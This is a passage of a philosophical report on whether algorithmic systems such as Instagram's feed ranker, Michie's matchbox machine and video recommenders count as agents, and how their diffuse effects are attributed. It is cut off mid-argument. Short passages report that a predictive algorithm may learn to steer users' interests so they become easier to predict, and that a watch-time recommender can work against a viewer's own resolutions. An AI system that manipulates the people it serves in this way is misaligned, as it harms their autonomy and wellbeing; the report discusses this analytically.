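# Whether complex algorithmic systems are agents, and how to attribute their diffuse effects

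## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Social media feeds, rent-setting programs, credit scores and fleets of AI agents affect the lives of many people, mostly in small ways. Some philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists call these systems agents, meaning things that act on their surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Others think the word misdescribes software, or that it properly belongs to the companies and markets around the software. The disagreement matters in practice because people who want to know what caused an effect, or who should answer for it, usually start by looking for whoever or whatever did it.

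### A feed ranker

A feed ranker is the program that sets the order in which an app shows posts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, describe the one behind Instagram Feed, which Meta runs. Each time a viewer requests posts, the late stage of the ranker takes a few hundred candidates and gives each candidate $c$ a score. Leaving some complications aside, the score is

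$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(c)$$

Each $p_j(c)$ is a large learned model's prediction of how this viewer will respond to the post, such as how likely they are to like it or comment on it, or how long they will look at it. The weight $w_j$ sets how much that response counts.

Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher, even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a friend's photo has a 0.30 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a comment, while a political argument has a 0.10 chance of each. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 2, the photo scores higher, by 0.34 to 0.30. If a comment counts 5 instead, the argument scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.40.

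Instagram tunes the formula's weights with a statistical search procedure that tries settings on live traffic and favours those that do well on a few headline metrics. Engineers can add or remove a term within hours, and they test every term in a live randomised experiment. Viewers' habits also affect the formula's output. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the like prediction and the viewer's past rate of liking, so a good part of the prediction doesn't depend on the post.

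Other platforms have similar arrangements. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a feed for 1.2 billion members. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily on the newest interactions and applies business rules after the model has ranked the posts. Advertisers are also part of the loop. The system in *TAGR* (2026) selects live-stream advertising on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, by estimating both engagement and commercial value, and it trains continually on users' responses. Snap uses models to estimate how differently users respond to a change, and it updates them weekly because user behaviour and advertiser spending shift, according to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025).

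Suppose a feed shifts over several months towards showing more arguments and fewer photos. What did this? The learned models only made predictions, which the formula added up. The search procedure adjusted the weights, but it did so to improve metrics that managers had chosen, using data on what users had clicked. One could say the company did it, although nobody there may have wanted more arguments.

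The word "algorithm" is part of the trouble. Strictly, the algorithm is the rule, in this case to multiply, add and sort. An algorithmic system is the software together with the data, people, rules and organisations that make it work. Even complete source code can leave most of that system hidden. When X published the code of its "For You" feed, Gregor Wiedemann commented in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the release was less transparent than it might seem. Earlier versions had openly shown a preference for Elon Musk's posts, but in the newer one a learned model controls the selection. The published code contains the instruction to run the model but little about which posts the model ranks highly.

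Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, warns for this reason against treating "the algorithm" as a thing in its own right, and doubts whether a chief executive who tells his engineers to boost certain users is engaged in *algorithmic* amplification at all. Seaver (2017), in *Algorithms as culture*, had already proposed that researchers study algorithms as "heterogeneous and diffuse sociotechnical systems". This wider term is more accurate, but a sociotechnical system lacks the clear boundary of a formula. Schinkel (2023), in *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, thinks the wider term leaves the object as hard to observe as before, and cites the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's remark that a computer is only an arc of a larger circuit, which always includes a person and an environment.

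### The senses of "agent"

In the weakest sense, an agent is any cause of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that agency in this sense is "virtually everywhere", since things that interact causally act on one another. This is also the oldest sense in English. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Agency* trace the word to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter. Nobody disputes that bleach and feed rankers are agents in this sense.

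A stronger sense of "agent" requires a goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, compare a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, with a grain of sand that the current carries along a similar path. Unlike the grain, the larva uses its own resources to get something done. They see no reason to deny that the larva is an agent, or that a robot vacuum cleaner is one when it maps a room and switches itself on as dust builds up. On their account, agency comes in degrees along seven dimensions: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, choosing, planning, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch scores very low on all of them. For convenience, this report uses "agent" alone for this goal-directed sense and names the other senses in full.

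Feed rankers fit this sense of "agent" awkwardly. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually count systems that only predict or categorise as agents, and the learned models inside Instagram's ranker only predict. But the larger system, which includes the search procedure, the metrics and the daily flow of clicks, has a goal of sorts and learns from feedback. So whether the ranker is an agent depends a good deal on which of these parts one counts as belonging to it.

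Most philosophers of action use a more demanding definition of an agent. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons. The standard theory adds that beliefs, desires or intentions must cause the behaviour in the right way. One of the encyclopedia's examples is someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. The person didn't intend to alert the burglar, but doing so still counts as their action because they did it by intentionally turning on the light. On this view, if a ranker has no intentions, then setting its users against one another is not even an unintended action of the ranker, though it may be an unintended action of the people who tuned it.

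A moral agent is an agent whose actions can be right or wrong and which, on the usual view, others can hold responsible. Dogs pursue goals, and perhaps act for reasons, without being moral agents. What else moral agency requires is an open question. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that at a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, Patricia Gautrin contrasted the view that moral agency requires conscious experience with the view that weighing alternatives and deciding in morally relevant situations is enough.

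Law uses "agent" in a separate sense that doesn't belong on this scale. A legal agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, as an estate agent does for a seller. The role depends on a relationship that carries powers and duties, not on any particular inner capacity. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) points to fiduciary relations, in which one party must serve another's interests, as a setting where AI agents would find it hard to meet the obligations of agency. Software that books flights for a customer resembles a travel agent, but calling it an agent does not by itself give it a travel agent's duties.

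### Diffuse effects

An effect, good or bad, is diffuse if it spreads over many people, causes or years, so that no single act or actor clearly produced it.

Diffuse effects are easiest to quantify when they are spread over many people. In online tests on LinkedIn, Hertel and colleagues found that their new ranker raised time spent by 2.10%. At that rate, someone who spends ten minutes a day on the feed would spend about 13 seconds more and never notice. A hundred million such people would together spend about 350,000 more hours on it every day.

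A single effect can also have many causes. If a city's landlords use several different pricing programs, and each program raises rents slightly when nearby rents go up, then all the programs contribute to rising rents, but removing any one of them would change little. The problems of online public life have the same form, which is perhaps why Lazar conjectures only that platform design is at least part of the cause.

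The effects of a slightly wrong credit score are spread over time. An extra half percentage point of interest on a $200,000 loan costs the borrower about $1,000 in the first year. By the time the total is large, the scoring model may have been retired and the staff who approved it may have left.

These kinds of spread tend to occur together. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes *Beyond the Individual*, an analysis of the harm AI does to society. According to that analysis, each person's share of such a harm may look too small to be worth challenging. The harm often appears only in the longer term, and the delay hides the causal link. It is also hard to make people feel responsible for conduct that does harm only in combination with the conduct of others.

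### Three questions that come apart

Anyone who says "the algorithm did it" has answered three questions, usually without noticing: whether the system is a single thing, whether it is an agent, and who is responsible for its effects.

The first is individuation, or deciding where one system ends and another begins. Instagram's late ranking stage contains a formula called TopRank, which fills the top of a session, and another called MainRank, which orders most of the rest. The earlier stages have their own scoring formulas, and Meta uses the same kind of term in its other apps. An engineer planning server capacity and a regulator planning an audit could count these as one ranker, two, or a dozen, and they could reach different counts without either being wrong.

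Counting how many things there are doesn't settle whether any of them is an agent. A bridge, for example, is one thing but not an agent. Finding one agent also doesn't rule out others. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group may consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself, so if the ranker is an agent, Meta may be one too.

Responsibility is a separate question from agency. The sponge larva is an agent but is responsible for nothing, and people who neglected a dam's upkeep are responsible for the flood even though the dam is not an agent. The two questions are still linked, because if only moral agents can bear moral responsibility, and a ranker is not a moral agent, then the ranker cannot be morally responsible. That leaves open which people, if any, are responsible.

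"Responsible" has several meanings. Being causally responsible for an effect means having helped bring it about. LinkedIn's tests are good evidence that the new ranker was causally responsible for the extra time spent, but they don't show whether anyone did wrong. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit. Legal responsibility concerns who must pay, stop or repair under existing law, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy, such as an employer whose driver ignored careful instructions. Someone can also deserve blame without being legally responsible. For example, an engineer who notices a harm and keeps quiet may have broken no law. Attribution, which means assigning an effect to its causes, deals only with causal responsibility.

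These kinds can diverge when algorithms are widely used. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) observes that no single actor's ability to take responsibility grows to match the growing reach of such systems. Some philosophers claim that there are harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap.

### "Agent" as a product name

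The dispute about agency is old, but in 2026 "agent" is also the ordinary name for a class of products. *Validity Is What You Need*, written in 2025, describes "agentic AI" as having entered mainstream industrial vocabulary for the first time. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building agents.

The product sense of "agent" is fairly definite. Foster (2026) sums it up in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". In his account, an automated trading program carries out strategies that analysts defined beforehand, while an agent built on a large general-purpose model receives a goal in ordinary language and works out a course of action as it goes. By that test, Instagram's scoring formula is not an agent, although it may well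 affect more people than most products called agents.

None of this implies intentions or moral standing. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) separates the technical term "agentic AI" from the moral and epistemic notions that philosophers discuss. People distinguish them less carefully in ordinary talk. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that this ambiguity is useful to developers, who can evoke an autonomous, deliberating being in public and, when pressed, say they meant a program that maps inputs to outputs.

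*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that official definitions have the same problem. It says that bodies such as the European Commission and the government of New South Wales credit the software with reasoning and deciding, and so regulate a deliberating agent that does not exist. It argues instead that the developer's instructions, permissions and control software strictly limit what an agent does. This argument seems insufficient, because permissions limit which steps the software can take without determining which it will take, and Foster's definition is about that remaining latitude.

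At the symposium that Facal reports, Jeff Sebo proposed to stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and to ask which capacities matter for the moral question at hand. That is sensible advice for a single chatbot. For a feed ranker one first has to say whose capacities are in question, those of the model, of the tuned system or of the company, and the main positions divide partly over this:

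- An algorithmic system is an agent if it behaves like one. The best-known criteria are Floridi and Sanders's, which *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) lists as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.
- Algorithmic systems are not agents at all, because they lack beliefs and desires, or because nothing matters to them.
- The agents are larger wholes, such as firms, markets or networks, and the software is a part of them.
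- Agency lies in the relations between people and systems, and neither side has it alone.
- Whether the system is an agent matters less than how long its effects last, how many people it reaches, how quickly it works compared with the people who might correct it, and whether it changes its own rule with experience.

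## The view that an algorithmic system is an agent if it behaves like one

Someone who sells candles through Instagram may notice that her posts do better when they end in a question. She decides that "the algorithm wants comments" and starts ending every post that way. If more people then see her posts, she has correctly predicted the ranking algorithm's behaviour without knowing anything about its formula. Several philosophers and computer scientists think this sort of successful prediction is the right kind of evidence for calling a system an agent. They consider how well talk of goals or learning fits what the system does, and leave aside whether it has a mind.

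### The intentional stance

The idea owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. People take the physical stance when they predict its behavior from its materials and the laws of physics. They take the design stance when they assume it will do what it was built to do, as they do with alarm clocks. They take the intentional stance when they assume it has certain beliefs and goals and will do whatever serves those goals given those beliefs. Dennett's standard example was the chess computer. Nobody could trace its circuits in time to make a move, but an opponent can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are.

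For Dennett, a system has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and gives the observer something the other stances don't, so there is no further question whether the chess computer *really* has them. The candle seller took the intentional stance towards the ranker, and it worked.

One worry is that we can take the intentional stance towards anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. One could say that the rock is trying to hold the water back. Dennett's answer to such cases was that talk of goals adds no predictive power, because anyone who knows the rock's size and position already knows what it will do. That seems right about rocks, but it makes agency depend partly on what else the observer knows. An engineer who can run Instagram's formula, for example, has less need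 to talk about goals than the candle seller does.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) object in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that the goal-directedness machine learning systems show from the intentional stance is "more apparent than real", because people fixed the objectives beforehand. Dennett would probably reject this contrast between apparent and real goals, because on his account a system has a goal if its behaviour shows the relevant pattern, wherever the goal came from.

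### Levels, states and rules

Dennett does not say how useful talk of goals must be before a system counts as an agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed criteria that an observer can check after specifying which features of the system to observe.

They call such a set of features a level of abstraction. More exactly, it is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated range of values that stands for a stated feature. Three people might describe the same car differently, and all correctly, because they use different levels. A buyer might consider its previous owners and its alarm, a mechanic the engine and the paint, and an economist the running costs and resale value.

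Once the level is fixed, the system's state at a given moment is the list of values that its observables have. A transition rule takes the system from one state to the next, sometimes with an input from outside. In notation that Floridi and Sanders don't use themselves, one could write

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $x_t$ is the input and $f$ is the rule, which may involve chance. A system is an agent at the chosen level if it meets three criteria:

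- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing state, and it can act on its surroundings in turn.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** experience can change the rule $f$ itself, and not only the state.

The view requires all three criteria because a coarser level of description would count too many things as agents. If one observes only that something produces an effect, a person and an earthquake look the same. "Autonomy" is meant in a thin sense here and does not involve choosing one's own values. One can also use adaptability to describe a system's effects without calling the system an agent.

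The criteria do not require goals, so a system can be an agent in this sense without being goal-directed. Floridi and Sanders left goals out deliberately. They wanted criteria that would also fit organisations and other groups, and they thought they could add a goal condition without excluding artificial systems.

### The matchbox machine

Their most instructive example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace consists of some 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a legal move. To make Menace's move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random.

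After each game, the operator adjusts the boxes that came into play, and with enough games Menace stops losing. If Menace lost, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. After a draw, the operator adds one more bead for each of those moves, and after a win, three more. Suppose a box holds one bead for each of four moves, so that each move has a 25% chance. After a win, the move Menace made has four of the seven beads, or a 57% chance of coming up next time. After a draw it has a 40% chance, and after a loss it has none.

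Whether Menace is an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to the opponent and make moves that the position doesn't dictate, so at that level it is interactive and autonomous. They can't tell from one game whether it changes how it chooses moves, but someone who watches a long tournament can see from the results that it does. At the tournament level Menace is therefore adaptable too, which makes it an agent.

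A third observer watches the tournament and can also see inside the boxes. For this observer, the numbers of beads are part of the state. The rule is always to draw a bead at random, then add or remove beads according to the result. The rule that seemed to change is fixed, and only the state changes, so at this level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

The same goes for a feed ranker. A viewer who keeps a diary of what Instagram shows her will find after some months that the same habits no longer bring the same posts. An engineer who can see the weights, the logs and the search procedure that adjusts the weights will find a fixed procedure working through its data. Floridi and Sanders accept this result. They think that when users can't inspect the code, the appropriate level is one that hides it. Publishing the code may not change this. X's release of its feed code revealed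 little about what the model had learned, much as the rules for Michie's Menace would without the beads.

### Moral agents without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders then extend the account to morality. They call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as any agent capable of such an action. They imagine two carers, H and W, whom we observe only through their responses to a hospital patient. Both meet the three criteria. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is an artificial system, but we can't tell which is which. They argue that if the human is a moral agent, then at this level the machine is too.

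To say whether a moral agent is good or bad, they use a threshold. Let $T$ be a function of the observables $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and let $\tau$ be a tolerance that people agree on beforehand. The agent is morally good if

$$T(o_1, \dots, o_n) \le \tau$$

holds at all times, and morally evil if some action of the agent breaks it. For an email filter, $T$ might be the percentage of messages that the filter puts in the wrong place. The formula may be exact, but the tolerance comes from human judgement.

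Diffuse effects make the choice of observables especially important. The few extra seconds that the new ranker took up in one LinkedIn member's day would hardly count toward a threshold on that member's time, but the combined seconds of all members would count toward a threshold on their total time. So a ranker could be morally good at the individual level and morally evil at the population level, and someone still has to decide which level to monitor.

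Critics usually reply that artificial systems have no intentions or free will, and that blaming them is absurd. Floridi and Sanders agree that blame is misplaced, but they distinguish being accountable for something, which means being the source of a morally qualifiable action, from being responsible for it, which also requires the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death although he had tried to avoid it. A search-and-rescue dog does good when it finds a missing person, even though it treats the search as a game. On freedom, they think it is enough that the system could have acted differently if it had chosen differently based on other information.

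"Accountable" is a confusing word here, because in ordinary English an accountable person has to answer for something. Floridi and Sanders use it to mean something close to causal responsibility for a good or bad effect, with the added condition that the cause is an agent. It is unclear how much this condition contributes. They recommend dealing with a harmful system directly, by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, and they compare this with building higher banks along a river that floods. But a river is not an agent, so the comparison shows that people can identify and correct the source of a harm without first establishing that it is an agent.

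### Who chooses the level?

If agency depends on the level of abstraction, and the observer chooses that level, the observer may seem able to make almost anything an agent. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the one Floridi and Sanders base their account of moral agency on is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality.

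One of their own examples, SmartPaint, illustrates the worry. It is a coating that changes its electrical properties when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. An observer who records only the electrical properties sees unprompted changes, so the paint is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer also records the vibrations, the paint becomes an agent. If the observer then learns how the paint works, so that each change follows directly from the data, the paint is no longer an agent, even though the paint itself is the same in all three cases.

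Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, defend a refined, epistemological form of the method, on which levels belong to our ways of knowing a system and need not be layers of reality. They answer the charge that anything goes by arguing that levels can be compared by how informative their descriptions are, how much they explain and whether they agree with the data. They add that most things don't meet all three criteria for agency at any level. For example, a magnetic strip that holds kitchen knives doesn't learn at any level.

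This reply deals with knife strips, but the trouble with Menace remains. Menace doesn't count as an agent at the most detailed level because its memory is then visible as part of its state, and its learning is a fixed rule working on that changing state. A sufficiently detailed description of a person would include the strengths of the connections in her brain, and on that description her learning might also turn out to be a fixed rule working on a changing state. So a critic can't use the detailed level to show that Menace is not an agent without risking the same conclusion about people. Floridi and Sanders, however, need a reason to prefer the tournament level, and the one they give is about what users can see. That gives users a reason to treat Menace as an agent, but it doesn't obviously give one to anyone who can open the boxes.

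Even people who accept the criteria can disagree about how to apply them. Formosa and colleagues adopt interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as the basis of agency but deny that current AI systems satisfy them. They argue that a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive, while language models rely on static data and can't change their own behaviour. This argument fits a chatbot whose training has ended better than LinkedIn's feed, whose models are updated daily. They also object that people set the systems' objectives, but the original criteria don't mention goals. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from a more demanding reading of "autonomy", which requires an agent to direct itself towards its own ends.

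### What happens to the designers

Calling the ranker an agent may also make it easier to forget who built it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue that designers remain responsible. They distinguish the user's view of a system from the designer's, and describe the system as controlled by a table.

If the system can't modify the table, it is clearly different from a human being from the designer's view. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They then consider a system that can modify its table completely, and can learn and have intentions in a technical sense that would satisfy Floridi and Sanders. They argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even then.

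Their conclusion about the modifiable system matters more for feeds, since a ranker that retrains is closer to that kind of system. It is also compatible with much of what Floridi and Sanders say, because a system can be the source of a harm while its designer is to blame for building it that way. But Floridi and Sanders doubt that one can always find an individual human to hold accountable, since teams write software, managers direct them, much of the code comes from elsewhere and later staff keep changing it. "The designer" is a simplification at Instagram, where one group may train the predictions, another tune the weights and a third choose the metrics.

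### The octopus's tentacle

In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca accepts that AI systems meet the three criteria but argues that the criteria are too weak, because an octopus's tentacle also meets them.

About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system lies in its tentacles. When the animal fetches food, the tentacle itself computes where to bend, which is difficult for a limb without bones. A severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. So the tentacle responds to what it touches and can move without instructions from the brain. It also seems to be adaptable, since it follows movement patterns that the octopus probably acquired through experience. The claim that it is adaptable is the least secure, because Figà-Talamanca presents the idea that the tentacle stores learned patterns as a hypothesis, and says that the brain stores what the animal learns about objects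 by touch.

Yet Figà-Talamanca thinks it would be a mistake to call an octopus's tentacle an agent. A severed tentacle might grip a piece of food and bend exactly as it did when attached. Back then the movement was *fetching*, because it brought food to the mouth. Without the octopus, an observer couldn't say whether the tentacle was fetching, inspecting or twitching. The tentacle lacks what he calls functional unity, which means that the same system generates its goals and pursues them. The brain on its own lacks it too, and only the whole octopus has it.

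He draws the same conclusion about AI systems. A self-driving car's software is driving only because someone wants to go somewhere, and a recommender works only in relation to a consumer who wants products or social connections. He considers the objection that a sailor's work also makes sense only as part of sailing the ship. He replies that we can describe a sailor's steering or calculating as intentional even in isolation, but not what a compass does.

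Defenders of the behavioural criteria could accept that the tentacle is an agent at a level where one observes only the tentacle. Figà-Talamanca responds to this kind of reply by arguing that a concept with so many exceptions no longer means what people use it to mean. I don't think either side can settle this by definition, but the argument shows that something can behave independently without having purposes of its own.

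The comparison to an octopus's tentacle is less convincing for feeds, because it is hard to say what larger whole the ranker belongs to. A viewer opens Instagram to see friends' photos, and the ranker shows her an argument because arguments do well on Meta's metrics. Treating the ranking as the completion of something she started leaves out those metrics. Figà-Talamanca allows that the larger whole may be a wider sociotechnical system, and he calls AI systems "contested scaffolds" partly because it can be difficult to say whose action they carry out.

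### Agency as a matter of degree

One response to these borderline cases is to stop asking for a yes or no. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer no definition of an agent. They list four characteristics and propose that a system has more agency the more it has of them, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it.
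- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time in the service of a goal, or rest on predictions about the distant future.

They compare two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the notes. A more agentic system receives only the topic and does the rest. They do not consider running unattended enough for agency, since many factory robots do so but act only within the factory and affect the product only as intended.

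By this list, Instagram's ranker has a fair amount of agency. Engineers specify metrics but not which posts to show, nobody approves the individual rankings, and the tuning procedure optimizes a metric. The ranker rates lower on planning because its formula adds up predicted responses to single posts. Chan and colleagues give no rule for combining the characteristics, so one can't say whether the ranker has more agency than a chess program, which plans far ahead but affects only the board.

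They also argue that a system which only predicts can sometimes be an agent, contrary to a common assumption. Depending on how its developers train it, even a simple predictive algorithm may have an incentive to shift users' interests instead of predicting them better. If people who watch one kind of video are easier to predict, then steering people towards those videos reduces the algorithm's error.

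Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They insist that using the word shifts no moral responsibility onto the system, and they point out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. In 2023 they noted that the systems they had most in mind were not yet in wide public use, which is no longer true. Timaite and Castelle, who place agency in relations, reject the idea of "increasing agency".

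Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, also sets aside the yes-or-no question, but he keeps the dimensions separate. An agential profile records how far a system has each of eight properties, which he drew from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI research. He works through the profile of a video recommender trained to maximise the time users spend watching, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from rewards.

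| Dimension | Meaning | Crook's rating of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about certain outcomes in varied contexts | High |
| Structural coherence | Its parts work together | High |
| Learning | Behaviour depends on experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Behaviour depends on context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starts actions without prompting | Low to moderate |
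| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Has a physical body in an environment | Very low |

Crook's ratings are rough, as he says, and they depend on his definitions. He rates the recommender lower on autonomy because it does nothing until a user opens the app. Floridi and Sanders would accept any change of state without an observed stimulus, such as overnight retraining seen by someone who has no access to the logs.

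Crook uses the profile to explain why people may not be on their guard against a recommender. People recognise agents automatically, mostly by their bodies, by movement that nothing else causes, by visible pursuit of goals and by persistence over time. Other properties, such as fast learning and flexibility, make an agent difficult to deal with. A runner who meets a growling dog immediately recognises it as an agent and changes her route. A recommender gives few of the signals that people recognise automatically, although it learns quickly and pursues its objective effectively. If its watch time rises when a viewer stays up later than she had resolved to, it is adversarial towards her in Crook's sense. The candle seller's talk of what the algorithm wants doesn't contradict this, because Crook is describing automatic recognition, not considered opinion. However, he infers the effect from research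 on how people recognise agents in general. A direct test would compare how users behave with and without cues that the recommender is pursuing a goal.

### A causal test

All these accounts describe what a system does. Kenton and colleagues also consider what it would do if its actions had different consequences. They count a system as an agent if it would then change its policy, which is the rule that determines its actions from its information.

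They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability $q = 0.9$, and otherwise it is on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

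If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If $q$ changes to 0.1 and the mouse learns about the change, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The rock in the pipe, by contrast, stays the same size if someone widens the pipe, so it was not blocking the water *in order to* block it.

Kenton and colleagues formally pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable comes about. The mechanism variable for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and those for its position and its reward contain $p$ and $q$. To find an agent, they change the mechanisms behind the consequences and check whether the decision rule changes in response. The change must last long enough for the system to learn of it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, doesn't test whether it would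 adapt. Under certain assumptions, their algorithms can use such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives of those decisions.

This has an advantage over defining agency by how well a goal summarises actual behaviour. Orseau and colleagues had proposed that an agent is a system whose behaviour one can describe more briefly by referring to an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition may count the rock as an agent, because its actual behaviour is optimal by accident. The definition also doesn't help when the behaviour is a single choice between two options, because the description is already as short as it can be.

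The test is awkward to apply to thermostats. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the policy generally does not once it is frozen.

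Suppose the tastes of a feed ranker's users change, so that political arguments now make them close the app while friends' photos keep them scrolling. In the first hour, the model and the weights are fixed, so the rule from inputs to rankings stays the same. Some rankings will still change, because the model takes viewers' past behaviour as an input. The frozen model therefore fails the test if past behaviour counts as input, but it may pass if past behaviour counts as part of the ranker's decision rule. The same choice arose over Menace's beads.

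Over a few days the result is different, because LinkedIn retrains its ranking models daily and Instagram's search procedure keeps trying new weights on live traffic. Both loops would adjust to the change in taste and rank the photos higher. Over a year, managers might replace the metrics themselves, and then the smallest system that accounts for all the adaptation includes the managers.

However, a longer window doesn't make the frozen model an agent, because the only thing that adapts is the process that replaces Monday's model with Tuesday's. So one has to choose a boundary for the system as well as a window. Anyone who calls "the ranker" an agent based on this test is probably talking about the retraining loop, which may or may not include the people who maintain it.

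The causal test is more useful than the others for diffuse effects because it separates what a system is directed at from what it merely causes. Suppose a feed has gradually filled with arguments and its users have become angrier. The ranker was showing arguments to raise the metrics if, after retraining, it would drop them when they still made people angry but no longer raised the metrics. The anger was a by-product if the ranking would stay the same when arguments still raised the metrics but made nobody angry. Whatever the test shows, the ranker may have caused the anger.

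Such an experiment would be difficult to run on a real audience because it requires a lasting change in how people respond, whereas an ordinary platform test changes the ranker and measures how people respond. Kenton and colleagues suggest that such experiments are easy to run in software simulations, but the simulated users would have to resemble real ones for the results to apply to real people.

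### Frame-dependence

The causal test can be applied only after someone has chosen the variables and specified how to measure and change them. In *Agency is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency is similarly relative to a frame of reference.

Figà-Talamanca summarises a well-known set of conditions for minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues. A system must be distinguishable from its environment, actively initiate interactions with it, and act according to a goal or norm that the system itself generates. For LinkedIn's feed, the boundary could enclose the model alone or the model with its retraining loop. Whether the feed initiates interactions depends on whether one starts the description with a member opening the app or with the nightly update. One could describe its goal as predicting clicks, holding attention or earning revenue.

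Agency can depend on how an observer frames a system without being unreal or a matter of taste. Motion is real even though a passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the ground. Once two people agree on the boundary, the time window and the observables, they can discover that one of them is wrong about whether the feed adapts. "The ranker is an agent" then becomes shorthand for a more informative claim that can be false, such as "over a week, the ranker with its retraining loop adapts its rankings to keep engagement high".

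Motion differs from agency, though, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another. Someone who can see Menace's beads can work out what the tournament observer will see, but no comparable rule covers all the frames in which people describe feeds. People choose a frame to suit their purpose. Someone who wants to predict how a feed will look six months after a change of metrics should include the retraining loop, because a description of the frozen model would give the wrong answer.

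Frame-dependence refines the behavioural view and is only a small problem for it when the aim is prediction. It is a larger one when someone wants the word "agent" to settle a dispute about responsibility. A company could describe its ranker in court as a fixed formula that only predicts, and in its advertising as a system that keeps learning what each viewer loves. Both descriptions could be accurate, each in its own frame. A judge would need some other reason to prefer one, such as who could have foreseen the effect or who could have changed the weights, and those facts bear on responsibility whether or not the ranker is an agent.

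## The view that algorithmic systems are not agents at all

Some critics think that behavioural tests are the wrong way to decide whether a system is an agent. They say a feed ranker isn't an agent, even if we can predict its rankings well by attributing goals to it. Some say this is because nothing is at stake for it, others because it has no reasons of its own, and others because nobody can hold it to account. These arguments have different premises, and each bears on a different sense of "agent".

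### The argument from life

A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poisons. Jaeger, a philosopher of biology, thinks agency starts there and that no algorithm has it. In Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent sets and pursues goals of its own.
2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has goals of its own.
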